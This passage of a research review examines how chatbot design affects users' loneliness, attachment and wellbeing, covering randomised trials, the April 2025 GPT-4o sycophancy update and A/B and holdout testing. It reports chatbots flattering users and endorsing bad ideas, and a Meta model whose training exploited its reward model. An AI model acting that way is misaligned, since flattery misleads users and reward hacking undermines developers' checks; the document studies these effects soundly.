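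Some decisions don't depend on what caused the correlation. In the example of 1,000 people, a company that offered support to all 180 heavy users would reach 100 of the 200 lonely people. Offering it to 180 people chosen at random would reach only about 36. The offer is well targeted even though the chatbot has no effect on loneliness in this example. But limiting heavy use would not make any of the heavy users less lonely, and would make some lonelier if the chatbot was helping them.

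When a decision does depend on the cause, a company needs stronger evidence the more harm a mistake would do. A reminder to take a break barely inconveniences users, so a company might reasonably introduce one on weak evidence that heavy use does harm. Cutting people off after an hour needs better evidence, because some of them may have nobody else to talk to that evening. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about gradual harms should prompt suitable studies rather than automatically make those harms a lower priority. By that argument, a company that sees this correlation in its own data has a reason to run a trial.

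A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision if it gets the direction right. Young and Dillon's simple comparisons got the direction right for both outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts, mostly from large online platforms, discussed how to predict the long-term effects of product changes. The participants expected predictions built from observational data to be biased, but those from two companies that used such predictions said that they usually led to the same launch decisions as the true long-term results.

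That is encouraging, but companies have few long experiments to check their predictions against, so they could miss cases where the predictions fail. The companies also based their predictions on the results of randomised short-term tests, whereas the correlation between heavy chatbot use and loneliness does not come from such a test.

### Randomising the amount of use

A few trials have randomised use itself. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on social health. With so few people, the 95% interval would extend almost 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate before any adjustment, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

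Another trial recruited about 300 first-year university students. One of the researchers told Crisis Now that they randomly assigned the students to chat with an AI, chat with another first-year student, or write one sentence about their day, for 14 days. PsyPost reported that the students who chatted with the AI ended up as lonely as those who wrote the sentence, while those who chatted with another student became less lonely. The choice of comparison matters because the chatbot did no worse than a brief diary but would have been a poor replacement for talking to a stranger.

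These trials gave people a modest amount of chatbot use for two or three weeks, but the worry is about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours. Zhao and colleagues' trial, in which people gave up assistants, is closer to a test of that worry. If each extra hour of use made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. The amount people had used assistants each day made no detectable difference to the effect of stopping, though a small trial could easily miss one.

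To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would need to randomise how much people use a chatbot. They could hardly instruct lonely people to talk to one for three hours a day, so they could recruit people who already do and randomly assign them to no limit, an hour a day, twenty minutes a day or no use at all. Comparing several levels of use would show whether loneliness rises steadily with use or only above a certain level. The limits would have to cover every assistant, and the model version would have to stay the same throughout.

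Some people would ignore their limits, so the researchers would first need to estimate the effect of being assigned each limit (the intention-to-treat effect), and then use the recorded minutes to estimate the effect of use itself. Pandora's experiment worked this way. The group assigned the most advertisements was meant to hear four times as many as the group assigned the fewest, but heard only 84% more, so the researchers used only the variation that random assignment had caused.

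The trial would also need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance threshold, before any adjustment for starting scores. If imperfect compliance halved the difference, it would need about 6,300 per group. The trial might also have to run for a long time, because nobody yet knows how quickly loneliness responds to a change in chatbot use. In Pandora's experiment, the effect of advertising on listening roughly tripled and took more than a year to level off.

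## Trials that randomise how the model behaves

Researchers can randomise how a chatbot behaves instead of how much people use it. One group might get a warm chatbot and another a cold one, with the same schedule, topics and pay. This is like comparing two model versions, except that the researchers decide how the versions differ.

### Turning one trait up or down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials with 3,534 British adults in all. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a personal bond with its users. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed lived experiences, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

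They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, each pair containing a warm and a cold reply to the same message, until adding the vector made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold one more likely. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

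The trials steered the model instead of giving it written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a model out of instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models following written instructions moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of warmth. The steered model moved by less than 0.25 points, at doses slightly stronger than those in the trials. The unsteered model was also easy to sway, so the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones.

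Raising the dose of the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5. Some of a warm model's effects may therefore come from sycophancy rather than warmth.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold model

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned about 400 people to each dose. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between the groups.

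| Outcome | Warm doses minus cold doses | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per conversation, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the gap would close after about eleven more conversations, but they may not. A trial with one conversation per person would have missed this decline.

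Attachment did not fade in the same way. Every week, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress. It was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm models, and the gap grew over the month.

The researchers also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder when the week's conversations ended. They found this pattern, which they regard as a sign of dependency, in 23% of participants. Warm models raised the rate by about 4 percentage points. But the pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and because the classification depends only on whether each rating was rising or falling, a very slight change could put someone in this category.

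The warm models had no discernible effect on emotional health, which mainly combines well-being, anxiety and depression, or on social health, which combines loneliness and social contact. The intervals make a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. However, everyone in this trial had a chatbot, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so the results would look the same if warm and cold models had both made people lonelier by the same amount.

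Engagement and attachment peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the warmest model's claims of human experience off-putting. Averaging over several doses can hide such a curve. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. This rate varied significantly with the dose, but the averages for the warm and cold models did not differ significantly, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

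### One conversation against a month of them

In the shorter trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool talked to the model in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. Kirk and colleagues randomised the dose within each trial, but not which trial people joined. People who sign up for a month of conversations may have more free time or more interest in chatbots than people who sign up for a single session.

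Comparisons between doses within either trial are therefore causal, but comparisons between the trials may be confounded. One of the study's more surprising findings is that, in the month-long trial, people assigned to discuss personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to discuss policy. That difference is causal, but it doesn't show whether the personal conversations lowered emotional health or the policy conversations raised it.

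The shorter trial offers a comparison group, but Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise who joined which trial. People who discussed policy for a month had emotional health 0.09 standard deviations better than those who had a single conversation, while people who discussed personal matters for a month had about the same emotional health as the single-conversation group. Kirk and colleagues cautiously suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But if people who joined the longer trial would have improved by 0.09 standard deviations anyway, the policy conversations had no effect and the personal ones did harm.

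Comparing the effect of the dose across the two trials requires only that the two groups would have responded similarly to the same exposure, even if they started with different attitudes. Warm models raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship by 5.8 points after a month and by a non-significant 1.3 points after a single session. This suggests that repetition matters, although a significant result in one trial and a non-significant one in the other don't by themselves show that the effects differ.

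### Changes that appear in every group

Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across all the doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. This is a change over time, whereas the 6-point gap between warm and cold models is a treatment effect. For an outcome such as loneliness, the change in any one group has three parts:

change in a group = background change + effect of using any of the trial's chatbots + effect of that group's version

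Subtracting one chatbot group's results from another's removes the two parts they share and leaves the difference between the versions. To separate the two shared parts, researchers need a group without a chatbot.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One randomly chosen group had a chatbot that was given no background information about them, another had one that was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had one that was given a profile based on a survey.

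In the group without personalisation, people's sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. It rose at almost the same rate in the two personalised groups. Averaged over the week, their ratings of closeness differed from the unpersonalised group's by less than 0.1 points, which chance could easily explain. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose in every group. If the trial had tested only personalised chatbots, researchers might have attributed all of these increases to personalisation.

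Akbulut and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to repeated exposure, which is plausible. But the topic also changed each day, and the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, so those who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out. Researchers could test the effect of repeated exposure by randomising how many sessions people have before a final conversation on the same topic. A comparison group without a chatbot wouldn't work, because its members would have no chatbot to feel close to.

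For other outcomes, a group without a chatbot would have helped show whether chatbot use caused a change. After the five days, people in the unpersonalised and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Talking to a chatbot might have caused this, or people might have answered differently after a week of thinking about their relationships. The fall did not appear in the survey group. Its members ended 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group, and this difference is a treatment effect.

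Random assignment also doesn't show which part of a treatment mattered. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the unpersonalised group, even though the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions they gave the personalised chatbots caused the difference.

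Trends over time also differ between trials. Closeness rose over five days in this trial, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial people felt less understood by the chatbot each week, at every dose. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so neither trend necessarily applies to chatbot use in general.

### Three weeks of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal problems. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. The researchers gave the sycophantic chatbot written instructions to affirm users' views and the challenging one written instructions to question them. For the neutral chatbot,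 they had a model remove affirming language from the replies.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people. The analysis of satisfaction was exploratory, though researchers had registered it in advance, so the result is worth testing again in another trial.

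Satisfaction was lower with the sycophantic chatbot (5.51) than with the neutral one (5.70), which could mean that sycophancy lowered it or that the neutral chatbot raised it. To tell which, we would need to know how people would have scored without a chatbot. The trial included a group without one, but the researchers asked about satisfaction in weekly surveys, and that group answered questions only at the start and end.

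Ibrahim and colleagues edited the neutral chatbot's replies because language models tend to be somewhat sycophantic by default. Ordinary GPT-4o was therefore probably more sycophantic than the neutral chatbot and less so than the sycophantic one. If so, making ordinary GPT-4o as sycophantic as the trial's sycophantic chatbot would probably have a smaller effect than the trial found.

### Comparisons with people who have no chatbot

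In Guingrich and Graziano's small trial of the companion chatbot Replika, the comparison group played word games. Both groups had a daily task, regular surveys and contact with the researchers, so these can't explain a difference between the groups.

Loneliness and social health didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.5 in the games group). The difference was gone by day 21. Replika may have made people want company, or the games may have distracted them from wanting it. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had continued with their task, compared with 62% of the games group.

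Recent trials of AI tutors also compare students with and without the AI, but the students who have it usually receive other things as well. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. A randomly chosen half used Google's Gemini in some lessons, and their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than those of classrooms with standard teaching (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49). The Gemini lessons also involved shared devices, work in pairs and a set lesson structure, so the effect may not be due to the model alone. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the nine-week trial. Students took tests only at the start and end, so the gain can't be divided between the two versions.

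*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Over a school year, students assigned to use the website and its tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in mathematics than students who continued with their usual remedial lessons. Most of the gain probably came from the extra practice, because earlier estimates for Khan Academy without the tutor are similar, and the typical student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Measuring the tutor's contribution would require a third group that used the website without Khanmigo.

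### From a trait to a named model

Most of these trials paid recruits to talk to a chatbot on a fixed schedule. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. This helped keep dropout low, but it also stopped the model from affecting people through how much they chose to use it. Outside a trial, people may talk for longer to a warm chatbot they enjoy and stop using a cold one that bores them. A warm commercial model could therefore affect people more than it would in a trial. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may behave differently.

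The assigned topics may push the estimates the other way. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support could do the most damage there. Sycophancy may affect someone less if they mostly use the model for help with tasks like spreadsheets.

Participants could also use other assistants. In the year before Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support. Someone assigned to talk to the coldest model for ten minutes a day could spend the evening talking to ChatGPT. Such outside use would probably shrink the difference between the groups. Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for it and got similar results, which is mildly reassuring, but the adjustment could introduce bias if the assigned chatbot affected how much people used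 others.

None of the trials of chatbot behaviour lasted longer than four weeks, but people may use an assistant for years. The results can't simply be extrapolated to longer use, because some effects shrank during the trials and others grew.

To apply a trait's effect to a named model, researchers also need to know how much of the trait the model has. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the warmth of replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model was about as warm as their steered model at a dose of 0.28. Going from there to 0.5 should make a model slightly more engaging and increase attachment to it, while going from 0.5 to 1 should do the opposite. The 6-point difference in separation distress is a poor estimate of either change because it compares doses averaging 0.75 with doses averaging −0.75, and two successive commercial versions may be much closer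 together than that.

Such a prediction also assumes that warmth has the same effect in a more capable model, perhaps one with a voice, and that nothing else changes. But a new version usually also differs in accuracy, speed and the length of its answers. The trials give good evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect how attached people become to it, and some evidence that it can affect their satisfaction with other people. They can't show how much a particular release changed its users. A company with both versions could measure this by randomly assigning users to one or the other.

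## The A/B test behind the April 2025 GPT-4o update

Companies that run assistants already assign users to model versions at random, usually to decide whether to release a new version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in such an A/B test. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas.

### How a version test works

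*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gives a new version to a random 10% of traffic and keeps another random 10% on the current version. It compares the two groups over the same seven days, so trends that affect both groups cancel out.

Meta uses two main measures. "Engagement breadth" is how regularly the average person was active during the week. "Engagement depth" is the average amount of use among people who were active at all. For each measure, Meta reports the lift:

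lift = (average with the new version ÷ average with the current version − 1) × 100%

Of the eight versions that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven had a positive lift. The largest lifts were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The depth figures are harder to interpret, because a version can affect who is active. If 50 out of 100 people on the current version send 10 messages each, and the new version only leads 10 more people to send 2 messages each, depth falls from 10 messages per active person to 8.7, although nobody has sent fewer. The average over all 100 people rises from 5 to 5.2.

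OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar procedure for ChatGPT. The company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side comparisons, in which one person sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. These comparisons show which reply people prefer, but they can't show how either version affects people, because each person sees both.

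### The release and withdrawal of HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, chose a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

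The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it gave more weight to the results from users than to the testers' doubts.

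OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

That earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as one of those updates. OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

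If GG was the comparison version in the A/B test, as seems likely, the test measured only what HH added to it. A series of such tests can miss a gradual decline. Suppose that each of five updates makes people 0.02 standard deviations lonelier, for a total of 0.1. A test would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one update. Comparing the newest version with one from before the five updates would require far fewer people to detect the total effect.

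### A real effect on the wrong outcome

The A/B test's measurements may well have been accurate. With random assignment, the most likely explanation for the results is that HH caused people to approve of its replies and come back more often. The complaints after the release don't contradict this, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and average approval can rise even if a minority hates the change. But OpenAI's account gives no sample size, duration or effect sizes, so outsiders can't check the results.

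The public may also have received a slightly different version from the one test users had. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. If the test users didn't have that message, the test couldn't have measured its effects.

OpenAI's main mistake was to treat approval and return visits as evidence that HH was good for people. People can like a chatbot and keep returning to it even when it is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live trial in which 800 people used one of two variants of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. According to Platformer's account of the study, people who received sycophantic replies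 felt more justified and were less willing to make up after an argument. Yet they rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to ask it for advice again. A company that recorded only ratings would have chosen the sycophantic variant. The comparison was extreme, though, and some of the difference may have come from the harshness of the other variant.

Sycophancy isn't harmful on every measure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average, even though the chatbot was sycophantic. A company therefore can't work out a model version's effect on people's welfare from how much it flatters them or how much they like it.

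Return visits are ambiguous as well. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. Often it does, but a return visit counts the same whether the person came back because ChatGPT sorted out their taxes or because they have stopped talking to their friends.

The A/B test was a weaker check because OpenAI had trained HH partly by rewarding the kind of replies that earned a thumbs-up from users, and the test then recorded thumbs-up ratings. A good result could confirm that the training had worked, but not that user approval was a sensible goal.

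*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, argues more broadly against version tests. If a company releases only the versions that keep users coming back, the process resembles natural selection, and flattery, needless follow-up questions and a reluctance to admit ignorance could spread without any engineer intending it. The essay acknowledges that this pressure is weak, since each test gives only a yes or a no. The pressure is much stronger when the same signals are used in training. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, ChatGPT showed users side-by-side comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o.

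### Too short a window

A test that recorded the right outcome could still end too soon, because effects can change over time and some even reverse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warm models' lead in engagement shrank over the month, while the gap in attachment grew. A one-week test would have covered only the first five conversations, overstating the lasting gain in engagement and understating the gap in attachment.

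*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for well-being, recommends asking willing users to complete established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, days or weeks later. A company could send these to both groups in an A/B test. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, it would need about 6,300 replies per group. If 5% of people replied, it would have to invite about 126,000 per group. It would also need to check that the version people had didn't affect who replied.

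If everyone moves to the new version after a week, a survey six months later measures only the lasting effect of getting it a week before the other group. To learn what six months of use does, the company has to keep the two groups on different versions for six months.

### Too few people for rare harms

The worst harms may affect so few people that they barely change an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but a large enough A/B test could.

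OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which can serve as a rough starting rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If a new version raised the rate to 0.10% among that many users, an extra 150,000 people would show such signs in a week.

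If *p*₁ is the rate with the current version and *p*₂ the rate with the new one, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With *p*₁ = 0.0007 and *p*₂ = 0.0010,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0016985 ÷ 0.00000009 ≈ 148,000

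In groups of that size, we would expect about 104 people to show signs with the current version and 148 with the new one. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about 16, so the test would usually detect a gap of 44. With 10,000 people per group, we would expect 7 and 10, and chance would typically shift the difference by about 4, so the test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the rise.

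The test could need many more people, because OpenAI's detection system produces false positives. Suppose half of the 0.07% are false alarms and the new version increases only the real cases, by the same proportion as before. The measured rate then rises to 0.085% instead of 0.10%, and the test needs about 540,000 people per group.

This measure has problems that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The system looks for signs in conversations, so a friendlier version could raise the measured rate just by making people more willing to describe their symptoms. If people stop using ChatGPT when they become seriously ill, they disappear from the weekly figures. The 0.07% figure also dates from October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so the rate in April may have been different.

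Large developers have enough users for such tests. Two groups of 148,000 would together have been about one in 1,700 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. They would have been about one in 4,000 by October 2026, when Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* put the weekly total at more than 1.2 billion. Academic researchers who have to recruit and pay participants could hardly run a trial this large.

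### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. But return visits remained a target. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

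No developer appears to have published a comparison of users' welfare between two model versions. OpenAI came closest in two safety reports. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) says that a safety review during "online experimentation", which presumably means A/B tests, found no increase in undesirable responses concerning self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on an August update, gives the same result for a model that had done significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

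Both findings are about what the model wrote, not how its users fared. They also don't include figures or group sizes, so readers can't tell whether the experiments were large enough to detect a rare problem.

In its next attempt to reduce flattery, on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and also made its replies shorter. *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (Infobae, 2026) reported that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on the company's mental health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68. Users may benefit from less flattery or be harmed by more errors, and we can't tell which effect is larger from scores for the model's replies.

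### The case for version tests

An A/B test can catch failures that other checks miss. Before releasing the twelfth version of its model, Meta compared it with the previous version using a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. On messages from real users, the reward model scored the new version higher 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. In the live A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they set a limit on reward-model win rates for later versions.

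An A/B test can also catch a bad version while only a small group has it. This failed in April 2025 because OpenAI wasn't measuring the relevant harm. Its expert testers noticed something wrong, but their impressions couldn't show how much the version affected users or whether some benefited. OpenAI had already assigned users to versions at random, so it could have investigated this by asking a sample of each group how they were sleeping or whether they had recently fallen out with someone. Asking such questions would, however, make it harder to justify running the test without users' consent.

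## Holdout groups kept for months or years

An A/B test usually ends when the company releases the new version to everyone, because nobody is left on the old one. A holdout group keeps the comparison going. Before the release, the company picks a small share of its users at random and leaves them on the old version. It then measures both groups in the same way, perhaps after one month, six months and a year, and subtracts one average from the other each time. Wider social change cancels out, as in a short test, but people have time to form habits, get bored or learn what the new version is bad at.

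Large online platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, while their teams measure progress against holdout groups over six to twelve months, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper records a workshop of platform employees and academics.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random holdout group of users who see almost no ads, assigning people to it when they open their accounts. By 2022, the group made up 0.5% of all users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people, some from this group and some who saw the usual ads. The researchers offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, and a few of the offers were real. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads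 and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so time spent would have been a poor guide to how much people valued it.

Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner. The survey also reached only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. A developer could still copy the approach by sending a loneliness questionnaire to a holdout group it already keeps for commercial reasons.

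A holdout, like any test that randomises individual users, misses effects that spread to people without the new model. If employers start to expect faster work because most people have a new model, held-out employees feel that pressure too. Cunningham and colleagues note a similar limit in long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on people reading posts but not on people writing them.

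### Effects that grow, fade or reverse

People may use a new feature more at first simply because it is new, which researchers call a novelty effect. In a primacy effect, the benefit grows as people get used to the feature. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com home page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people clicked more because the button no longer did what they expected, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

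Other effects take longer to settle. Sigerson and colleagues, whose workshop drew on 15 online platforms, report that a change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the remaining effect keeps halving every 30 days, the share of the final effect visible after *t* days is

1 − 2^(−*t*/30)

A one-week test would show 15% of the final effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. In Pandora's advertising experiment, the effect on listening grew for more than a year. In a Pinterest test, by contrast, notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

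Effects on people's social lives may also take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial of giving up AI assistants, the gap between the groups in how many people they dealt with each day widened as the trial went on. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent and independent participants felt when the trial ended, but they did two weeks later.

In a few cases, the long-term effect was the opposite of the early one. Facebook's ranking formula includes rules that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. The company applied fewer of these rules to a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

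YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. When Facebook began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on it at first but more after a year. Microsoft deliberately gave some Bing users worse search results. They searched more to finish the same task, but gradually came back less often.

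In all four cases, lower quality produced more activity at first and less later on. Flattery from a chatbot might do the same. OpenAI's HH version brought people back more often during its A/B test, and a long holdout could have shown whether they kept coming back. But the public evidence for these reversals is limited. The two-year Facebook result comes from a book, the YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in another book, and no one has published the size of either later effect. Facebook may also have added quality rules during the two years, so the groups may have differed more at the end than at the start.

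Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought such reversals were rare and exaggerated in the public literature because they make good stories. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other, but could not find one. Workshop participants identified three exceptions: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that push players to spend money, and some pricing tests.

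Companies' long-running holdout groups provide useful evidence about clicks, visits and revenue, but little about loneliness or skill, which the companies seldom track. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so they have fewer long records of harmful changes than of helpful ones.

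### Google's test for learned behaviour

A long test can show that two groups differ without showing whether the people themselves have changed. Google's search advertising team faced this problem when it wanted to know whether seeing many ads teaches people to ignore them. A group that sees more ads will click a different number of them, partly because the page is different and partly because the people have learned to respond to ads differently.

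In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separate the two by giving both groups the same product after the test ends.

gap during the test = effect of the current product + learned effect  
gap after the test = learned effect

Suppose a group shown extra ads clicks 5% more often than the comparison group, but 2% less often once both groups go back to the usual number of ads. People in the first group have learned to ignore ads, and their clicks on the extra ads had hidden the change.

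With this method, researchers learn the result only after the test ends, and tests at Google usually lasted about three months. The team therefore added another group that also saw extra ads, but drew its members afresh each day from people who normally saw the usual number. Each day, both groups saw the same page, so a difference in their clicks reflected their past exposure. The learned effects rose or fell quickly and then levelled off. Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years.

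Some changes in behaviour don't last. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a study of a Spotify experiment, found large effects on how many podcasts people followed, but the effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended.

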